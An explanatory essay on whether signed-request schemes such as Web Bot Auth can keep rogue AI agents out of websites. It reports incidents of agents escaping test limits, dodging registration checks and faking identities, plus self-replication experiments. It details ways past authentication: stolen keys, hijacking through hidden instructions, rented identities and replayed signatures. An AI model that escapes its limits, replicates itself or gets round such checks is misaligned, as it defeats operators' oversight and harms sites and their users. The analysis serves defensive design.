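# Whether Cryptographic Authentication of AI Agents Would Keep Rogue Agents Out

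## What rogue agents need and what a credential check can tell a website

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, running code or buying goods, with little supervision. Many agents now visit websites on behalf of customers, so a site that blocks every bot loses business. Cryptographic authentication is one way to tell agents apart. The company that runs an agent attaches a digital signature to the agent's requests, and the website checks the signature to find out where the requests came from. Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet), does this for ordinary web requests. Payment networks are building their own versions for purchases.

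These schemes let honest agents identify themselves, but that does not establish that they would keep out rogue agents. A rogue agent is an AI agent acting outside the control of its developer and of any person or company answerable for it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. That criticism is fair if the word implies a motive, but the definition used here depends only on whether somebody answerable is in control. A website's operator would also want to know this before letting an agent in.

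### Three cases

Researchers worry most about a copy of a model running on its own, on machines that no accountable person controls, with no company to contact or account to close. This can happen after someone steals or downloads the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), or after an agent copies them.

A second kind of rogue agent has an operator (the company or person that runs it and holds its signing key) but has exceeded the limits the operator set. The operator can usually switch it off once somebody notices, but until then the agent may still have valid credentials.

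Criminals and hostile states also run agents. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack around thirty organisations, with AI doing some 80–90% of the work. The group controlled those agents but would not answer for them. An attacker like this also has people and money, so it can pass checks that would stop an agent acting alone.

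*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) divides rogue activity differently, into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut judged in October 2026 that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical but perhaps near. On that reading, the copy running on its own is still hypothetical, but website operators already face the other two cases.

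### What a rogue agent would need

Much of the thinking about runaway copies of AI models goes back to the "rogue replication" threat model that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set out in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such an agent needs computing power to run, which it must either pay for or steal. Earning money, spending it and renting servers usually require accounts, and the provider of an account may ask who the applicant is.

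The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) turned this list into a set of tests, RepliBench, which covers obtaining resources and model weights, copying the weights onto new machines and staying there. In UK AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the leading models did well at obtaining computing power, including navigating the interfaces of companies that rent it out. They did worse at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access. So even then, the models were better at the step that a credential check could obstruct.

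Some ways of getting resources involve no credential check. Software alone can create a cryptocurrency wallet, without a bank or an identity document. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that cryptocurrency converts so readily into goods and services that an agent able to acquire it can, in effect, acquire resources generally.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a 2026 incident in which an AI agent got past a website's registration checks. Anthropic had set its model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. The agent set out to publish a software package on PyPI, the public library of Python code. To open an account there it needed an email address, and to get the address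 it needed a phone number. It tried to get money to pay for a number and failed, then found a free email provider and completed the registration another way. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had nothing to do with the exercise.

The agent did not get past the payment barrier, but it could use another email provider that required less. One episode can't show how often agents succeed, but it suggests that when a site accepts an email address as proof of identity, its check is only as strict as the least demanding email provider an agent can find.

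UK AISI reported another case that August, from cyber tests in which it had allowed internet access and switched off the providers' misuse filters. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The fake identities took the agent little effort, but the attempt failed because the human maintainer read the code, spotted the problem and declined it. IST also noted that the agents in these incidents, including those from OpenAI that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, seemed focused on finishing a task rather than on any wider aim. All of them had operators, and none was a copy running on its own.

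### How close a free-standing copy is

Air and colleagues tested whether an agent could break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. They prompted the agent to do the break-in and counted a success when the copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, which copied a different model's weights because it has no access to its own, succeeded in 29 of 36. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36. In another trial, one prompt started a chain that passed through three more machines, in three countries, in 2 hours 41 minutes.

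The targets were easy because each had one planted flaw and no defences. People also gave the agents their goal, so the results measure whether agents can replicate, not whether they would try to on their own. The trend is still steep under these conditions.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much less powerful hardware, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A small model got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of device they tried. Small models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The researchers expected small models to be capable enough for the whole sequence by the end of 2026. Copies might take days to double in number, and there would be no central point at which to shut them off.

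A copy of a rogue agent running on hacked televisions has not signed up for anything, and no cloud provider has checked its identity. It faces a credential check only when it tries to use a site that requires one, for instance to sell its work, buy a service or open an account. It can do a lot before then if hacked machines supply its computing power.

*personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents whose character and goals are stored in text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could replicate by copying these files without copying the much larger model weights, and each copy would call a commercial model over the internet. Each copy would then need an account with a model provider, which could cut it off. In a comment on the post, its author expected this dependence to fade as open models improve.

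### Keys and signatures

The check uses a key pair, which consists of two linked values, one secret and one public. Anyone who has the secret value, called the signing key, can sign as its owner. The operator publishes the other value, which can't be used to sign.

Suppose a shopping agent sends an auction site the request "bid 2". In this toy example, the signing key is 27 and the public key is the pair 55 and 3.

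1. The operator's software turns the request into a number. Here each letter counts as its place in the alphabet and each digit as itself, so b, i, d and 2 give 2 + 9 + 4 + 2 = 17.
2. The software raises 17 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 8. That is the signature. The agent sends "bid 2" together with the 8.
3. The site adds up the request for itself and gets 17. It then takes the signature and uses the public key: 8 to the power 3 is 512, and 512 divided by 55 leaves 17. The numbers match, so the site accepts the signature.

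If somebody changes one character of the request in transit so that it reads "bid 9", the site computes a sum of 24. The signature still yields 17, so the check fails.

This is a small version of the RSA signature scheme, and it is easy to break. Anyone who sees that 55 is 5 times 11 can work out the secret number, 27. Commonly used RSA keys replace 55 with a number of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in any practical time. Real systems also replace the sum of letters, which gives "bid 2" and "dib 2" the same result, with a function for which nobody can feasibly find two requests with the same result.

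Many agents use a weaker credential called a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it, without proof of ownership. An ordinary API key, the password-like code that a program sends to use an online service, is a bearer token. Someone who copies a token in transit can use it straight away, whereas someone who copies a signed request gets that request and its signature but not the signing key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, a site can't tell which of them is calling, and the organisation can't cut off one without cutting off the rest.

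### Four questions for a website

A site that has checked the signature on "bid 2" knows that the request came from somebody with access to the signing key that matches a certain public key, but it does not yet know the signer's name.

To learn who operates the agent, the site needs someone to vouch that the public key belongs to a particular company or person. The site can rely on that claim only as far as whoever vouches for it has investigated. A key belonging to a web address registered yesterday passes the cryptographic check as well as a bank's key does.

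A signature establishes who is making a request (authentication), but not what they are allowed to do (authorisation). If a customer has allowed bids of up to 2 and the agent itself bids 9, the signature on that request is still valid. The site, or whoever takes the payment, therefore needs a record of the customer's permission. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, can carry such permission from a person to one program. Otsuka and colleagues found that it does not extend to longer chains, in which one agent hands part of its job to a second, which then hands work to a third. Each step should narrow the permission, but no widely deployed standard lets a site verify that it did.

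A credential is close to useless as evidence that an agent is safe. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Text the agent reads on a web page can also change its instructions after the operator has enrolled it, without changing the model or the key. They conclude that more engineering alone will not close gaps of this sort. That seems right about safety, though it can understate the signature's value. A site that knows which operator to call, bill or block has some hold over a misbehaving agent, even if it could not have predicted the misbehaviour. It has no such hold over a runaway copy, because there is no operator to call.

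### Ways past the gate, and how to judge it

A rogue agent can get past a gate of this kind in four ways:

- It can steal a signing key, or forge a signature without one. The site then sees a valid signature from an operator it trusts.
- It, or the person behind it, can hijack a credentialed agent, meaning one whose key or token sites already accept. Hijacking usually works through instructions hidden in what the agent reads. The signature and the operator are both genuine, and only the purpose has changed. An agent that exceeds its limits unprompted looks just the same to the site.
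- It can rent an identity, by paying a real person or company for the use of a genuine account. A know-your-customer check (KYC), in which a provider verifies an applicant's legal identity, confirms that the person exists. It does not show who will use the account next week.
- It can arrive unsigned. Ordinary browsers do not sign their requests, so a site that wants human visitors has to leave some way in for traffic without a signature.

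A gate can be judged partly by how many rogue agents it admits and how many honest agents it refuses. Because rogue agents are likely to be a small share of traffic, even a low rate of wrongful refusals can turn away far more honest agents than rogue ones. As a hypothetical example, if a site had a million agent visits a day and 1,000 were rogue, a gate that stopped 95% of the rogue visits and wrongly refused 2% of the others would admit 50 rogue visits and turn away 19,980 honest ones. Many shops would switch off a gate that refused so many honest visits.

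Cost to the attacker and time until removal belong together. An attack for profit pays when

daily gain × days inside > cost of getting in.

If a rented identity costs $50 and earns $20 a day, the attacker breaks even after two and a half days. A site that removes the identity within two days makes the attack unprofitable, even though it hasn't kept anyone out. The attacker's access lasts for the detection lag (the time between the first misuse of a credential and someone noticing it) plus the time that revocation (cancelling the credential) takes to reach every site that accepts it.

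This calculation works less well for an agent that isn't after money, or for one that runs on stolen computing power, since its failed attempts cost it almost nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also argues that as rogue agents replicate, copies that evade detection and earn money more efficiently would displace the rest. If so, the share of rogue agents that a gate stops would tend to fall over time, and a site would have to keep measuring it.

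## How agents sign their requests and how sites check them

Websites have traditionally recognised bots by name and by network address, and a rogue agent can get around both. Every web request carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program making the request. Nobody verifies this text, and the IETF's minutes of July 2025 note that "anyone can claim". Honest agents also have a reason to leave their own name out. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent driving the Chromium browser may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

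An operator can also publish the network (IP) addresses that its agents use, and sites can check each visitor against the list. An address is harder to fake than a name, but many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company owns those addresses, and little ties a published list to the business renting them. When the operator gives up a machine, another customer may get its address, so a rogue agent on the same cloud could end up with an address that sites trust. A dedicated block of addresses avoids this, but it is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to set up and may carry its previous users' bad reputation.

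An agent could instead share a password with each site it visits. That works for a few partners, but no operator can arrange it with every site on the web.

Web Bot Auth lets a site check a signature instead of a name or an address. Its cryptography comes mostly from a general method for signing parts of a web request. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2023) set out that method in *HTTP Message Signatures*, which the IETF published as the standard RFC 9421 in February 2024.

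### From proposal to working-group draft

Thibault Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, posted the first two drafts to an IETF mailing list in April 2025. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, published the proposal on its own site on 15 May and began accepting the signatures in July, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). The IETF chartered a working group on 23 October, and its steering group's announcement, *WG Action* (IESG, 2025), set April 2026 as the date for a finished specification.

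The working group missed that date. Several participants at its November 2025 meeting wanted to know what problem they were solving before looking at solutions, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations. The group adopted the protocol as its own document on 1 September 2026, after sites had been using it for over a year. As of early December, the document seems not to have been revised since. It is still a work in progress and expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

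Participants also asked why existing tools were not enough. Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity when they open an encrypted connection, as a lighter-weight approach. But a signature on the request itself stays with it when intermediaries pass it on, and neither side has to change its encryption software. Another suggestion was DPoP, which ties a login token to a key. Meunier replied that DPoP could work, but that HTTP Message Signatures suited a first attempt better while it was unclear which parts of a request agents should sign.

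### The three headers

Suppose the shopping agent from the earlier example belongs to a company called Shopbot, and it opens the page for lot 412 on an auction site. Under the September draft, its request could look like this, with the long values shortened and some line breaks added:

```
GET /lots/412 HTTP/1.1
Host: auction.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://shopbot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
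    ;created=1788868800;expires=1788955200
    ;keyid="k7Qe...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB3x...:
```

The top two lines are an ordinary request for a page. Web Bot Auth adds the three headers below them:

- **Signature-Agent** tells the site where to find the operator's key directory, the web address at which it publishes its public keys.
- **Signature-Input** lists what the signature covers. Here that is "@authority", meaning the domain that the request goes to, and the Signature-Agent header. It also gives the times of signing and expiry, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. These two are noon on 8 September 2026 and noon the next day, in universal time.
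- **Signature** holds the signature itself.

A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig1" marks the three as belonging together. The "keyid" is a fingerprint that software computes from the public key, so an operator can't pick one to match somebody else's. The tag shows that the signature was made for Web Bot Auth.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent made in August 2025. The request's Signature-Agent header names chatgpt.com in an older format. The signature covers more than Shopbot's. It covers the domain, the path of the page, the method (whether the request fetches or submits something) and the Signature-Agent header. It expires an hour after signing.

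### The check, step by step

The verifier is the website, or the network in front of it, that checks the signature. It works through the request as follows:

1. It reads the three headers. If it can't make sense of them it may refuse the request, and it may ignore any signature that lacks the web-bot-auth tag.
2. It fetches the key directory from a reserved location on the domain that Signature-Agent names. The connection must be encrypted, and the verifier must not follow a redirect to some other address. It then keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.
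3. It looks for a key that has the stated fingerprint and that this particular address publishes.
4. It rebuilds the text that the agent signed. The agent does not send this text, so the verifier assembles it from the request as it arrived, using the list in Signature-Input.
5. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the rebuilt text, as in the "bid 2" example.
6. It checks that the signature has not expired.

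For Shopbot's request, the text in step 4 comes out as:

```
"@authority": auction.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://shopbot.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1788868800;expires=1788955200
    ;keyid="k7Qe...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

If a verifier skips part of step 3 and looks up keys by fingerprint alone, a rogue agent can easily impersonate another agent. The rogue agent could publish a key at its own address and make one correctly signed visit, so that the auction site stores the key. On its next visit, it names shopbot.example in the Signature-Agent header but signs with its own key. The site finds that key in its store, verifies the signature, and records a visit from Shopbot. Shopbot cannot detect or stop this because the site never contacts Shopbot's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up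 the address and the key as a pair.

Jonathan Hoyland raised the opposite worry in November 2025, according to IETF meeting minutes, that anyone can publish a copy of someone else's public key at their own address. A copied public key does not let anyone sign requests, but it could mislead a site about whose requests it is receiving. To address this, the September draft requires every signature to cover the Signature-Agent header, so a request that Shopbot signed can't pass as one from the address with the copy. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, updated in August 2026, also requires operators to sign the directory, which stops a stranger from registering a copy.

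Step 2 is risky for the site because a stranger chooses which address the site contacts. An attacker could name a machine inside the site's own private network, or a server that sends an enormous file very slowly. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to limit the size and duration of these downloads and to refuse private network addresses. Cloudflare asks operators to register their key directories beforehand, which reduces its need to contact unfamiliar addresses.

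The check can also be inconclusive, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. The draft recommends that sites treat "unverified" as separate from both "verified" and "invalid", and weigh it alongside whatever else they know about the visitor. If a site trusted unverified requests, a rogue agent could get in simply by naming a directory that doesn't work.

### Reusing a copied signature

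Shopbot's signature covers the domain but not the page. Suppose the auction site also keeps an archive of past sale prices at /sold-prices, and Shopbot is the only bot it allows in.

At noon, Shopbot's agent requests /lots/412. At three o'clock, someone who has found that request's three signature headers in a server log copies them into a request for /sold-prices. The site rebuilds the signed text, which contains the domain, Shopbot's address and the list of parameters. None of these has changed, so the signature is still valid, and it doesn't expire for another 21 hours. The site sends the archive and records a visit from Shopbot. The copier could submit forms to the site in the same way, because the signature doesn't cover the request's method or content either.

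If the agent's signature had also covered the path, the signed text would have included the line `"@path": /lots/412`. When the copier asked for the archive, the site would have put `/sold-prices` on that line, and the signature check would have failed.

Reuse of this kind is called a replay. The draft requires an agent to cover at least the domain or the full web address, and leaves the rest to the agent. Covering more leaves less room for replay, but each addition has a cost:

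| What the signature covers | What a copier can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domain only | Fetch any page or submit any form on that site | Lowest, since an agent can reuse the signature |
| Domain, method and path | Repeat that action on that page, with a different query or content | A new signature for each page |
| Method and full address | Repeat the request with different content | The signature fails if an intermediary reorders the query |
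| Method, full address and a digest of the content | Repeat the request as it stands | The agent must hold all the content before sending any of it |

Reusing a signature also saves bandwidth, because web compression can send a repeated header once and refer back to it afterwards. Meunier and Major reject this as a reason to sign less of the request, since anyone who sees a reusable signature can replay it. The draft still allows an agent to sign only the domain. A site where agents spend money or change records should require more, which it can do by refusing the request with a reply that lists what must be signed.

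### Expiry times and nonces

Even if an agent signs every part of a request, someone who copies the request could resend it unchanged (the last row of the table), which could be enough to place the same order twice. The signature's expiry time limits how long a copy can be used. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare advises operators that a minute is often enough.

A short limit makes legitimate requests more likely to fail, because the signature may have expired by the time it arrives if the agent's clock is wrong or the network is slow. The agent also has to sign more often. This seems a small burden for an agent that shops or fills in forms, since it makes few requests compared with a crawler that downloads whole sites.

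Agents can also include a nonce, a random value used only once. The site records each nonce and refuses any signature whose nonce is already recorded. This would stop an exact repeat, but all the servers that accept requests for the site have to share one record. They must also look up and store each nonce in a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both get through. A site that receives 1,000 signed requests a second would have to store 60,000 nonces if signatures are valid for a minute, and 86.4 million if they are valid for a day.

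The draft lets each site decide whether to use nonces. Cloudflare recommends that agents send them, but as of August 2026 it did not check them and relied on short expiry times instead. A copied request therefore passes Cloudflare's check until it expires, even if it includes a nonce.

### Who is in a position to copy

Agents normally send their requests over an encrypted connection, so someone watching the network can't read the signature. Meunier agreed in a mailing list exchange that this lowers the risk of impersonation. The remaining risk comes mostly from intermediaries that handle the request unencrypted, and from the logs they keep.

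*Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, a slide deck Hoyland and Patton prepared for the working group's November 2025 meeting, describes two such cases. In the first, a proxy on the agent's side, such as a VPN provider, copies a request and sends it again later. A nonce prevents this if the site checks it. In the second, a site uses two cloud providers, and one of them receives a request and replays it to the other. A nonce doesn't help here, because the providers don't share a record of used nonces and the dishonest one would lie about its own. If the site charged bots $0.02 a request, a million replays would add $20,000 to the agent operator's bill.

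Their remedy is to mix into the signature a random value that only the two ends of an encrypted connection know. A replayed request travels over a different connection with a different value, so its signature fails. But an honest proxy between the agent and the site also creates a second connection, so signatures on legitimate requests sent through it fail too. The remedy is also harder to build because many programming tools hide the details of the connection from the developer. The September draft does not include it.

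A rogue agent would therefore have to break into a system such as a proxy or a log store, then replay a request before its signature expired. The experiments by Air and colleagues suggest that some agents could break into poorly defended machines. If signatures expired after one minute, old logs would be useless, and the agent would have to read requests as they came in.

Careless operators can make this much easier. Some might create one long-lived signature and use it for everything, or ask customers to paste it into other tools. Either practice turns the signature into a bearer token, and Meunier and Major advise against both.

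### Checking at the site or in front of it

A site can check signatures on its own servers, which is simple and leaves the decision to the site. Rijo reports that in most deployments, a network in front of the site checks them instead. The network can fetch an operator's directory once and use it for all the sites it serves, and it spares those sites the computing work.

The site then depends on the network. If the network rewrites the domain, the path or a signed header before passing the request on, the site cannot repeat the check. If the network passes on only the result, the site has to trust that result. The site or the network can also save work by checking one signature and then giving the agent a session cookie for its later requests. The cookie is again a bearer token, so it should expire no later than the signature and give no more access than the signature did.

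Relying on a network also means relying on the version of the protocol it supports. The September draft requires agents to write the Signature-Agent header with a label, as in Shopbot's request. In its August documentation, Cloudflare lists that form as a cause of failure and asks for the older one, without a label. Unless Cloudflare has changed this since, an honest agent that follows the September draft will fail its check, so operators have to send different headers to different sites. The draft allows verifiers to accept both forms, so the mismatch may not last.

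### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. It "says nothing about who operates the Agent", they write, and it does not show that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request.

The address can be misleading. Someone could register shopb0t.example, with a zero, and sign every request correctly. The verifier would rightly confirm that the requests came from that address, but an employee reading the log might mistake them for Shopbot's. The draft also lets an agent point to a key file at any web address instead of the reserved location on a domain. On a shared hosting service, any customer might have put the file there, so the host's good reputation is not evidence that the agent is trustworthy. A rogue agent that couldn't pay for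 a domain could in principle put its key on free hosting and produce valid signatures.

An agent can also abandon a blocked address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them across visits. A list of blocked addresses will therefore do little against an agent willing to change its address. A list of approved addresses works better because newcomers start with no privileges, although this includes honest newcomers.

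The signature also does not identify the person the agent is serving. Even when a request carries two signatures, one from a customer's agent and one from the remote browser it uses, they show only that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, not that the agent gave the browser permission to act for it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare complained in November 2026 that websites can see the agent but not the user, and so bear the cost of disputed orders and abused passwords. Cloudflare announced a coalition that would take delegation to standards bodies. In the meantime, it offers its customers a scrambled account identifier that lets a site act against one abusive user without shutting out everyone else on the same agent.

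### Why the designers accept this limit

The protocol is meant to let an agent and a site deal with each other without any earlier arrangement. Both small developers and rogue agents can therefore publish a key and start signing without asking anyone. To stop agents from changing addresses, some organisation would have to decide who may have an address and recognise those it had already turned away. That organisation would gain a great deal of power over who can use the web. Under its charter, the working group is to avoid such bottlenecks. The charter also excludes tracking bots' reputations, the identity of end users and detecting bots that do not take part.

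Some participants thought that even this modest scheme went too far. At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor described a consumer group's bot that checks which prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it different prices or block it. He also feared that the scheme would create a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare, who had presented the original case for the work, acknowledged a risk of centralisation as reputations build up. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) offers an alternative in which a bot proves that it belongs to a group without revealing which member it is. This would protect the price-checking bot but make it harder for a site to single out a member that caused trouble.

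Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity at all, or only use it as a poor stand-in for its behaviour. Her objection applies strongly to rogue agents, because an agent that has exceeded its limits still has its key and its good record.

Companies that fight abuse want the identity anyway, because they can attach a record to it. *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation to the IETF by a member of Google's reCAPTCHA team, explains that anti-abuse systems put much of their effort into detecting automation, so agents are "guilty by association". A site that knows an agent's operator can track the operator's reputation and report bad users to the operator. The operator would then have a reason to remove those users, because they hurt the reputation of the whole service. This works only on agents with a reputation to protect, and a copy of a model running on its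 own would first have to build one.

### What signing does prevent

Web Bot Auth makes it much harder to impersonate another operator. A rogue agent can easily copy Shopbot's user-agent string and may be able to rent an IP address that Shopbot once used, but neither gives it a signature that matches a key in Shopbot's directory. To get one, it needs the signing key, a recently copied request, or control of the directory. Shopbot's operator can also move its agents to new machines without asking sites to update their address lists.

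The protection is complete only when an operator signs every request. If Shopbot's operator does, a site can turn away any unsigned visitor that claims to be Shopbot. According to Rijo, Google has been signing only some of its agent's requests, so a site cannot conclude that an unsigned visitor claiming to be that agent is an impostor. Google still advises sites to rely on network addresses and reverse DNS (looking up the domain name registered for an address) by default, and to treat signatures as a supplement.

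## Who issues agent credentials and what they vouch for

A website that has verified a signature from shopbot.example still has to decide how far to trust that address. Anyone can publish a key, so the value of a credential depends on what its issuer knows about the agent and its user, and on what the issuer can do if the agent misbehaves. Some issuers build their own agents, while others rent browsers to other people's agents. Networks such as Cloudflare also keep lists of the signers they accept.

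### Model providers that sign for their own agents

OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, which works through a browser on OpenAI's machines. A valid signature shows that a request came from those machines, so a site with a complaint knows to contact OpenAI. OpenAI can tell which account gave the agent its task and can suspend that account. The signature does not identify the user or show whether the user has any right to do what the agent is doing.

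Google is moving more cautiously. In March 2026 it introduced the name Google-Agent for agents that run on its infrastructure and browse at a user's request, such as Project Mariner. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reports that Google is experimenting with signing requests as agent.bot.goog. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, some of its agents do not use the protocol. Google explains that websites have spent decades building systems around user-agent names and IP addresses, and that changing these systems takes time.

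The evidence that Anthropic uses Web Bot Auth is second-hand. *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide last reviewed on 31 August 2026, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare as companies that have put it into production. A site should look for Anthropic's own key directory before writing a rule that depends on Anthropic's use of the protocol.

SecurityWorldMarket's *Cloudflare partners with browser firms on privacy protocol for internet* (2026) reports that the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft Edge have committed to developing a related protocol with Cloudflare. It would let people and bots prove, without invasive tracking, that their traffic is not malicious. The commitment concerns browsers and does not mean that Microsoft's own agents sign their requests.

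### Platforms that sign for their customers

Many agent developers do not want to run hundreds of browsers themselves, so they rent them from a platform such as Browserbase. Amazon offers a hosted browser in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, and added Web Bot Auth signing to the browser as a preview in late 2025.

When the platform signs, the site learns which platform the browser ran on. The developer who rented the browser from the platform may have thousands of users. The platform knows the developer but may know nothing about those users.

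When Browserbase joined Cloudflare's programme, it announced that it would be able to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way. The cryptography proves only that Browserbase made the assertion, so the site has to judge how carefully Browserbase checked. A criminal who can open an account on a platform gets the same signature as an honest customer. So does a runaway copy of a model, if it can pay and pass the platform's checks on applicants.

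Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* says the company used to generate believable browser fingerprints (the device details that a site can read) and handle CAPTCHAs so that a session could pass for a person's, a method it called "stealth". It now keeps the browser's details consistent between visits so that sites can recognise a returning agent, and ties this to Web Bot Auth in a product called Verified. Browserbase argues that most of its customers were doing legitimate work and that sites suspected them because they looked new on each visit. That is plausible, but a site should still ask whether a customer who loses a verified browser can carry on with an unsigned one.

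A platform can sign for its customers because the signing key stays on its servers. Signing is harder for an agent that people download and run themselves, because any user could extract a shared key from the program and sign as the developer. Either the developer has to keep the key on a server that signs on request, or each user needs a separate key.

### Lists of approved signers

Cloudflare introduced a category called "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the conditions: end users generally direct the agent, its platform signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Cloudflare kept signed agents separate from its older "verified bots", such as search crawlers, which work for a single company.

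On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare retired the signed-agent category and made its members verified bots. It now labels each entry "direct" if only one operator can send requests under that name, or "intermediary" if many end users can.

To join, an operator fills in a form, which Cloudflare reviews. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* documentation requires a bot to identify itself honestly through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses or reverse DNS, so an agent labeled "Verified" may not sign its requests. The bot must also behave acceptably, which includes keeping to a reasonable request rate, obeying robots.txt (the file in which a site lists the pages that bots should leave alone), and not having been caught attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

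Cloudflare can remove a bot if, for example, its traffic does not match its stated purpose, an attacker takes over its addresses, or its security flaws go unpatched. Since July, Cloudflare may also remove all of an organisation's bots if the organisation repeatedly breaks the policy, or follows it with one bot while breaking it with another. This discourages a company from running one compliant bot just to appear trustworthy.

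Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced in October that the company would keep checking bots after admitting them, including whether they obey robots.txt and respond properly to status code 429, which sites use to tell visitors to slow down. These checks are more informative than a single review, but they mostly measure whether a bot follows a site's crawling rules. An agent could pass them by visiting once, without sending requests too quickly or breaking robots.txt, and still place an order with a stolen card.

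| Issuer | What its credential or listing supports | What the site still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (ChatGPT agent) | The request came from the provider's own systems | Who the user is and what they allowed |
| Browser platform (Browserbase) | The request came from a browser that the platform runs | Which customer rented it, and who that customer's users are |
| Network with a list (Cloudflare) | The operator identified itself and met a policy on behaviour | Whether this visit is honest |

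### One key for everyone or one for each customer

A platform can sign for all its customers with one key or give each customer a separate one. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, and 9,999 of them each send an agent to the same online shop ten times a day to buy something. The other is a criminal who sends an agent there 500 times a day to test stolen card numbers.

With one key, the shop sees 100,490 visits from a single signer. If 2% of honest payments fail for ordinary reasons, the criminal's 500 failures raise the overall failure rate to about 2.5%, which the shop could easily miss. If the shop notices, it can block the key, but it then loses 99,990 honest visits to stop 500 bad ones. It can also report the problem to the platform, but if the platform takes three days to find the customer in its logs, the criminal tests another 1,500 cards.

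If each customer has a separate key, the shop sees one signer whose payments all fail. It can block that key within minutes and keep serving everyone else.

Lee describes how Cloudflare separates traffic on a shared platform. Its Browser Rendering service rents out browsers, and Cloudflare's own URL Scanner, which inspects web addresses, uses that service. URL Scanner has a different signature from the platform's. In 2025, URL Scanner qualified for the verified-bots list, but the platform did not because its traffic came from many different customers.

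Giving each customer a separate key also has drawbacks. Sites can compare their records to track a customer who uses the same key everywhere. Key directories also get larger. At around 150 bytes per public key, 10,000 keys make a 1.5-megabyte file that every verifier has to download and refresh. A blocked criminal can open another account and get a new key, so the benefit depends on how hard the platform makes that.

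When a platform's customers share one key, a new customer has the platform's reputation from its first day, which helps a rogue agent as much as an honest start-up. When each customer has its own key, both start with no record, and a cautious site would limit what either can do.

As a compromise, the platform could sign with one key but add a pseudonym for each customer that differs from site to site. It could compute the pseudonym by applying a one-way function to a secret, the customer's number and the site's name. The shop would see "83f1" on every visit from the criminal and could block that pseudonym. The auction site would see the same customer as "c20a", so the two sites could not match their records by pseudonym alone.

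In its 2025 presentation to the IETF, Google's reCAPTCHA team argued for pseudonyms and did not ask for anyone's legal identity. It wanted to track the reputation of each customer or user behind a platform so as not to "penalize everyone for the bad actions of a few".

The site has to trust the platform to assign pseudonyms honestly. A careless platform could give a blocked customer a new pseudonym, and the site would not recognize the customer. The platform must also choose whom each pseudonym represents. Suppose one of its customers is a travel app with 50,000 users. If the whole app has one pseudonym, the site can't use it to block a criminal user without blocking all the others.

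### Cloudflare's Hashed User ID

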